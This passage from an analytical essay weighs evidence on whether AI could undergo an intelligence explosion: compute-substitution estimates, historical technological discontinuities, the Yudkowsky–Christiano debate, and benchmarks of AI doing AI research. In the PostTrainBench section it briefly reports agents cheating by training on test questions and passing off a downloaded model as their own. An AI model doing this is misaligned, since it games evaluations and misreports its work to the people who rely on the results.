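A company that stopped buying chips would keep the gains it had already made at large scale, so the first row is probably too pessimistic for it. But it would no longer get the part of measured progress that comes automatically from larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also offers a more hopeful reading of the same history, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If the supply were fixed, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that use it better. Academic laboratories already do some of this, but nobody knows how much there is to find.

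### Whether researchers can replace compute

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. With more thought, they might choose better tests and need fewer of them. If they can do this without limit, a vast automated workforce could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. But if every advance needs a minimum amount of testing, extra researchers would soon be waiting for computers.

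Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when their relative price changes. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case implies when compute is fixed:

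- If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and r above 1 leads to an explosion.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, because labour makes up only part of research effort. This is the case in which Ho and Whitfill divide r by three.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed team of people could produce one without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

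Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and they asked how much more research compute per employee the companies used as a result.

In the first version of the calculation, σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is 2.58. When compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a company uses about six times as much of it per employee. On this estimate, compute and researchers look like strong substitutes, and a software-driven intelligence explosion remains possible.

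In the second version, Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, so they count how many such experiments a company can run instead of measuring its total research compute. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. On this estimate, an explosion driven by software alone looks very unlikely.

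The results differ because the price of the second input moved in the opposite direction. A single calculation became much cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of running an experiment nearly as large rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. Buying much more of an input as it gets cheaper suggests that it can replace other inputs, but spending more on it as it gets more expensive suggests that other inputs can't replace it.

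Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly records of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a separate estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs only 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio would not change σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but it would if the true ratio shifted over the years. The second estimate is especially sensitive to this assumption, because fixing the ratio also fixes the number of large experiments each company could run. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

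The first version has a different weakness. If it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, but σ fell sharply. The estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. Another method lowers σ to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, which is within the margin of error. Whitfill and Wu say their alternative checks give similar results, but in theory this one leads to the opposite conclusion about an explosion.

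### How much a shortage of compute would allow

Software progress may become much faster before limited compute stops it from accelerating further. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an online essay, considers what would happen if a company had an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers but no additional compute. For one plausible setting, equivalent to σ = 0.83, the standard formula implies that software progress would become at most about 30 times as fast.

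The ceiling depends heavily on σ. If labour and compute have equal weight and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the largest possible speed-up is 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ):

| σ | Largest speed-up from unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.9 | about 500 times |

A tenfold speed-up needs σ of at least 0.77. Limited compute could therefore prevent growth from accelerating forever but still allow a dangerous burst. The burst would be smaller if compute mattered more than labour. For example, giving compute a weight of two-thirds cuts the ceiling from 30-fold to about 8-fold. If σ is close to zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, there is no burst.

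Recent history gives some support to Davidson and Houlden's assumption that better thinking can always make up for scarce compute, in which case compute would set no ceiling on progress. Compute per researcher has changed enormously over the past decade, and research didn't stall for lack of either, as it might have if the two were very poor substitutes (a very low σ). But this evidence is weaker if the input that matters is the number of large experiments, which may have changed much less.

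### The size of a useful experiment

The disagreement is mainly about whether researchers can learn what works in the largest models from much smaller ones. If a test with a thousandth of the compute gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand tests in place of one at full size. A fixed reduction in test size speeds up research, but compute stops being a limit only if AI researchers keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller tests, so that the number of useful experiments grows along with the workforce.

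More efficient algorithms don't remove the computing limit by themselves. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make experiments and final training runs more efficient in equal measure. A company that can now run an old experiment with half the compute can also use its full supply to train a better model. It then has to test ideas for that better model.

The evidence is mixed on whether small tests can predict how well an algorithm will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and that more research could improve these predictions. Gundlach and colleagues' results, however, imply that a small test would have greatly understated the value of the transformer. They suggest that some algorithms may even do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, and a company that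 relied on small tests would discard these. But the transformer's advantage grew with size even across their own small models, so someone who tested several sizes could have spotted the trend with little compute.

### Naam's estimate of the shortfall

The technology writer Ramez Naam, usually an optimist about new technology, thinks the existing data count against a sudden intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that AI progress has not visibly accelerated and that maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

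The argument about exponential resources depends on the scale used to measure capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points. This is a steeply diminishing return, because every further 4.5 points requires twice as much compute as the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures capability as the exponential of the same index. On that scale, each doubling of compute multiplies capability about 90-fold, and the same models seem to show enormous increasing returns. The shape of such a curve therefore cannot show whether an explosion is coming.

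Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is less vulnerable to this objection. It draws on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where the choice of scale cancels out because a scale that makes capability respond more to better algorithms makes research respond less to capability by the same factor. The remaining dispute is about how much AI helps researchers. With a fourfold gain in productivity, the figure Anthropic's engineers reported, the loop falls short by a factor of less than two. With a 1.4-fold gain, the low end of a METR survey of technical workers, it falls short by a factor of about seven, which is within Naam's range. Both productivity figures are self-reported.

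Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, calls Naam's case cogent but says it rests on many assumptions. He adds that AI is improving so fast that it may become strongly superhuman even without an intelligence explosion.

### The experiment that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill conclude that further analysis of historical data would add little, and that experiments would be more useful. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves an algorithm. Random allocation would avoid a basic flaw in the historical data, which is that the companies with the most compute also hired the most people and trained the largest models.

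To measure substitution, a laboratory would have to vary labour as well. One group could receive twice the researchers, another twice the compute and a third twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone produced nearly as much progress as doubling everything, compute would not limit progress much. If it produced almost no more than an unchanged team, a shortage of chips would soon limit the gains from automating research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests replacing the human researchers with AI systems to reduce the cost, which would also bring the test closer to the situation it is meant to predict. A cheaper but weaker option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would expect in each case.

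The experiment would also have to include the largest models. Ho and Whitfill recommend testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. A laboratory could limit some teams to small experiments, let others run bigger ones, and then try every team's best algorithm in a full-size training run. If the small-experiment teams did about as well, the main assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic calculation would no longer hold. Very few organisations could do the full-size runs, because they take as much compute as training a leading model.

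## Precedents for sudden jumps in evolution, technology and AI

Data on research returns show how fast a trend moves, but not whether AI could leap ahead of its trend. To judge that, people on both sides of the takeoff debate look to precedents in which some ability rose slowly for a long time and then shot up.

### From apes to humans

The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. The two lines separated about seven million years ago. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this with the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 would be about one year, though the essay calls the comparison forced.

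Yudkowsky argues that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. If so few changes gave apes the capacity for metallurgy and nuclear physics, then some small additions to a mind must bring very wide abilities. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as writing that the gap between apes and humans "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. An AI laboratory might cross such a threshold after years of building useful but limited systems.

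Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could go unused for millions of years. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument". AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should find the easy gains early and in small steps. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before remembering to hire a sales department. Sales would then jump, but only because the company had, strangely, neglected them until then.

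In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that AI might follow a different curve from evolution's. Yudkowsky objected that a reason to doubt the precedent is not evidence for smooth progress, and that designs with such broad abilities exist whatever evolution was selecting for. He is right about that, but Christiano's reply removes much of the reason to expect AI developers to find such a design as suddenly as evolution did.

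In his debate with Yudkowsky, published in 2013, Hanson attributed human success more to culture, which let people copy one another's discoveries and pass them on. If sharing explains most of that success, the rise of humanity is a poor parallel for a cleverer brain in a single project.

Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that culture removed a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, whereas AI developers adjust the network directly and keep the result. This is a good reason not to expect the same leap again, although millions of AI copies that shared new discoveries instantly would also be unprecedented.

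### AI Impacts' search for discontinuities

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for jumps in 38 technological trends. To find likely cases, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs, according to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They then picked measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data.

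The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, it has added a hundred years' worth of progress in five years, which is a 95-year discontinuity. They called a jump large if the discontinuity was at least a hundred years, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke an established trend.

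Ten events produced large, robust jumps:

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
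| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

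Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, this share is at best an upper limit for technology in general. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that jumps were most frequent in single features of a product, such as a ship's size. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, including doubtful ones, against 0.7 for trends in other measures. A determined builder can push one feature very far by neglecting the rest. The *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. A leap in one AI benchmark may likewise be weak evidence of overall usefulness.

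Some jumps came from steady progress that reached a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster every year, but their speed didn't count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. When one did in 1919, the record speed rose about fourfold at once. Someone who had followed the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted the jump, and the same was true of the missile in 1957.

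Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace says this was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Nuclear explosives

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump mainly to physics, since nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones.

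Nuclear weapons did not bring a comparable jump in value for money. In 2014 dollars, the explosive power of a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 from TNT itself and $16,800 from an early atomic bomb, or $111,000 including development costs. The comparison is rough because the figures for conventional explosives exclude the rest of the bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, nuclear weapons cost about a tenth as much as firebombing for the same number of deaths, so by that measure the advantage took several years to appear.

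The jump also coincided with a surge of spending. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests the money may have come because physicists foresaw the jump. Their belief that a bomb was feasible mostly dates from about 1939, and small yearly budgets would have made little sense because the project needed an enormous sum to work at all.

Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to a nuclear reactor is about the start of a chain reaction, not the power of bombs. The 7,000-year leap in the power of bombs is therefore not evidence that AI has a similar critical point.

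### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. It had learned partly from records of human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and after three days it won by 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated how far ahead of trend this was. He first measured strength in handicap stones and got about five years. He then used Elo points. The new system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so it represented 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years.

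Christiano attributed the jump to earlier neglect of Go, since DeepMind's large team was competing with much smaller efforts. The history of chess supports his explanation, because programmers had worked on chess intensively for decades and AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. Yudkowsky worried that people could choose, in hindsight, whichever measure made progress seem predictable, but Christiano answered that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before the jump.

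### Emergent abilities in language models

Researchers have also reported jumps as language models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that the scoring often creates the jump. If an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. Steady improvement on each token therefore looks like a sudden leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the curve became smoother. In a large collection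 of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every case. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their average error in predicting text fell below a certain value, even with gradual scoring. Some of these thresholds may be predictable. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to forecast when models without that training would begin to succeed at it, looking ahead to models trained with up to four times as much compute.

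An all-or-nothing score can still be the right way to judge danger. A computer attack that fails at one of its ten steps may do no harm, so smooth progress on each step could abruptly change what an attacker can achieve.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure important software, and said the model's hacking skills were a leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index that mostly measures the ability to exploit known software flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

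The model's advance in finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code library curl, which other AI tools had already checked. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

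Whether a model looks like a jump in general capability also depends on what it is compared with. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* reports Naam's finding that Claude Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's own models but not the trend across all laboratories, because Anthropic had previously been behind OpenAI. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that the analysis is meaningful.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano disputed

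The 2021 exchange was mainly about whether a dangerous AI would have weaker predecessors with large effects of their own. Christiano expected it would, arguing that before any system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one would have done so in a month. Yudkowsky answered that a predecessor can have most of the technology without having most of the effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% slower than the Flyer, and no forerunner of Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

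Christiano replied that the Wright Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was an industry. He expected the same of AI, because once a technology is valuable, many well-funded teams work on it and leave few large gains for an outsider to find.

EfficientZero, a game-playing system, soon tested this view by learning Atari games from perhaps a quarter as much play as its predecessors needed. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he considered Atari a neglected benchmark where progress had already been fast. Yudkowsky thought advanced AI might come from a neglected area too. Christiano accepted that his view depended on this not happening, and said that big applications from clever insights in uncrowded fields would seriously challenge it.

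They also disagreed about the moment when AI takes over its own development. Christiano argued that AI would be only about as fast as human researchers when it overtook them. Research might then double in speed after a year, again after six months and again after three more months. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the pace of AI research well enough to tell when AI and human researchers were equal. Even Christiano's version could end in a very fast takeoff, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

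Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction on which they clearly disagreed. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records one, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, though readers of the post disagreed on whether this met the exact terms of the bet. The result favours Yudkowsky on the date but provides little evidence about jumps. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

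### Few cases, hindsight and the choice of measure

AI Impacts' ten events are not all independent, because four of the jumps come from three overlapping measures of speed across the Atlantic. Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and the one for image recognition had just two years of earlier data.

People also choose precedents after they know the outcome. Astral Codex Ten calls the result "reference class tennis", in which one side cites the Industrial Revolution, the other cites the atomic bomb, and neither can show which one AI resembles. A fairer test would be to choose a measure in advance and forecast its course, as the Olympiad bet did for a single date.

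A jump can also disappear if we assume a different trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth was hyperbolic, which fits the earlier data better. Even the correct curve may not be enough to predict when its effects will arrive. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that people can often extend a line on a graph for a year or two without knowing which height on it matters in the real world.

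Measuring a leap by the years of earlier progress it equals is also a problem for AI, because the same leap equals fewer years when the earlier trend was steeper. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a ten-billionfold leap. A tenfold leap overnight would count as only one year, far too little to appear in AI Impacts' list.

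## Experiments that test whether AI can do AI research

One way to test whether AI systems can take over the work of AI researchers is to give AI systems and people the same research task and compare the results. This is more direct than looking at precedents from other technologies, which can't show whether AI systems have that ability. The tasks tried so far range from making a short program run faster to carrying out a whole research project.

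### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure of how much work AI can do by itself. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the system can handle, and the system usually finishes several times faster than the person.

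METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve hides a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but among tasks of roughly that length it always succeeds at a third, always fails at another third and sometimes succeeds at the rest.

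In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a horizon of three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has one of 5 hours 20 minutes. Over the whole period since 2019 the horizon has doubled about every seven months, but it has doubled faster among recent models:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged test |
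|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both versions of the test show the acceleration, but changing the tasks alone shortened the recent doubling times by about a fifth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the new figures, suggests the faster pace may be temporary, because companies had only recently begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning and cannot keep multiplying that spending. A commenter on the post adds that at 80% reliability, growth seems to have returned to its earlier pace after OpenAI's o3, though recent models remain above the old trend line. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, however, says the trends at 50% and 80% look the same. The 80% figures can't settle this disagreement, because METR derives them from the same simple curve as the 50% figures.

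The test also has few tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR has timed people on five and estimated the times for the rest. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was already uncertain, with a 95% interval from under three hours to over twelve. METR (2026) later corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated some recent results, lowering them by up to 20%.

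The long-run trend is better supported than any single figure, because it covers a rise from seconds to hours. But the tasks are mostly programming, self-contained, and easy to score. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen.

### Tasks with a score to improve

Several experiments use open-ended tasks where the goal is to score as high as possible. An early one, *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024), gave seven machine-learning tasks to AI agents and 61 human experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, because they could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and twice as high with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts. The experts made much better use of extra time, which matters because real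 research projects last weeks or months.

*PostTrainBench*, by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), tests something closer to a step in the improvement loop. An agent receives a small language model that has had only its initial training, and has ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to improve its score on a given test. The best agent of early 2026 brought these models to an average score of 23%, against 51% for the versions that their developers had post-trained for general use. But on one test of using software tools, an agent reached 89% and the developer's version 67%. The developers had far more than ten hours on one chip, so the overall gap is weak evidence of how agents would compare with them given equal resources. The agents also sometimes cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded as their own.

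Anthropic repeats a narrower test with every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what it computes. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

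These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as gains in real training. Companies have already spent years improving their own training code, so it has far fewer inefficiencies left to fix. But every model starts from the same code, so the rise from 3 to 52 within a year shows a large improvement at this kind of work.

### Open research problems

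In a broader experiment, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

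The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and built the scoring. The agents also worked for about 800 hours in total, whereas two people working ordinary hours for a week would spend about 80. The most serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Agents did far worse when they had to match a successful invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to find a new training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covers only one invention, and the comparison is demanding because published methods are the ones that worked. Most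 human researchers given the same time would presumably fail too.

Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, describes an attempt by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues to judge AI on complete research projects. They took the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' authors then graded what the system wrote, giving it 2 out of 6 for one project and 1 out of 6 for the other.

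The system handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, reviewed the literature competently and noticed when it had made something up. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, seldom backtracked when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and computing power unused. Two projects are a very small sample, and authors may favour their own approach to a question. Some outside experts thought that tighter controls on the agent would fix part of these problems.

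### Choosing the next experiment

These are mainly failures of judgement, which researchers often call research taste. Anthropic tested one part of this judgement using records of its own researchers working with Claude. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a direction that turned out to be a detour, showed a model the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's step and the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time.

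Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, so it also tested the model on 127 moments when the person's next move was already strong. In these cases, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. This lower figure is some evidence that the judge did not simply favour Claude. It also means that handing every decision to the model would be a mistake unless people choose badly very often. If the two sets are typical of good and bad human choices, over two-thirds of human choices would have to be bad for the model's suggestion to win more than half the time overall. The model could still help as a second opinion if the researcher can tell which of its suggestions to take.

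*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures a related skill without using another model's opinion as the score. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for everyone, writes and runs the programs. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. If an expert needs all 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient with compute.

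In one experiment, 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, worked on eight tasks such as choosing training data and training language models. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt cost about $280 for the model and $9,100 for a person. Only about three experts on average attempted each task, so the model beat the best of a small group.

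This result bears directly on whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle from company records. On these tasks, a model that needs less than half the compute to reach the same score has the same effect as a chip more than twice as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn also made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero. A software-driven explosion would need such gains to continue as the workforce grew, which the experiment doesn't test.

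The trend is just as hard to interpret, because the same experiment shows a sharp acceleration on one measure and steady growth on another, and only the first looks like a sign of a takeoff. Efficiency with compute doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the final result, regardless of the compute used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

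Newer models have become better at making use of long attempts, which was people's main advantage in *RE-Bench*. After 30 hours of computing, 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. But people remained better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

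The tasks also provide a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop could be chance because there were so few tasks. The experts had also worked with the score visible, so the second figure probably understates how efficient the model is relative to experts under the same conditions. In most of these runs, the model built its own test to replace the missing one, as a researcher would.

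### The need for new ideas

Another model classified 540 of the final submissions in *TasteVal* by originality and found none with a truly new component. Most of the better ones combined published methods. None of the human submissions had a truly new component either, so this result doesn't prove that AI can't invent. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, or the tasks may not reward invention.

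In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested originality differently, by giving six language models the research literature as of 2025 and comparing over 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but fell far short on specific approaches. The measure rewards agreement with what people went on to do, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss.

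Anthropic argues that a lack of great ideas may not matter much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. That describes most of the work, but most of the gain may come from a few large advances. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the explainable gain in training efficiency to two, one of them the transformer. If progress depends on such advances, AI that only recombines known methods would speed up the work between them and then run short of things to improve. If many smaller improvements are enough, today's systems already have most of the necessary skill.

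### Programmers with and without AI

Unlike these experiments, a 2025 study by METR measured whether AI helps people work faster. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each task. The programmers expected the tools to save about a quarter of their time. They took about a fifth longer with AI, but afterwards still believed it had made them faster.

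The tools dated from early 2025, and the programmers knew their projects unusually well, so the slowdown doesn't apply to today's AI researchers. The programmers' mistaken belief about their own productivity is more likely to matter now, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies is staff estimates of their own productivity. In METR (2026), a survey of technical workers, METR's own employees, who know about this result, gave lower estimates than any other group.

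METR began a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for programmers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to posts that reported the first estimate as an 18% productivity boost.

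The trial was also losing the people AI helped most. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks where they expected it to save the most time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the true gain was probably larger than the trial measured and that recent models do speed programmers up substantially. It also calls the method unreliable because many programmers now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer shows how much work a person gets done. Both trials came before Mythos Preview, so they don't measure how much the most capable current systems help.

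### Why a high score need not mean faster research

METR's time horizon compares AI with someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor. A company's own researchers already know its code and past experiments, so they would finish the same task sooner. Their tasks also depend on colleagues and half-finished work elsewhere in the company. So an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of their work.

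Automatic scoring also favours AI, because models get the most practice at tasks that a program can grade, and benchmarks contain such tasks. When METR had people judge the whole result, AI performance dropped substantially. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own organisation's work, including planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best models scored 65%.

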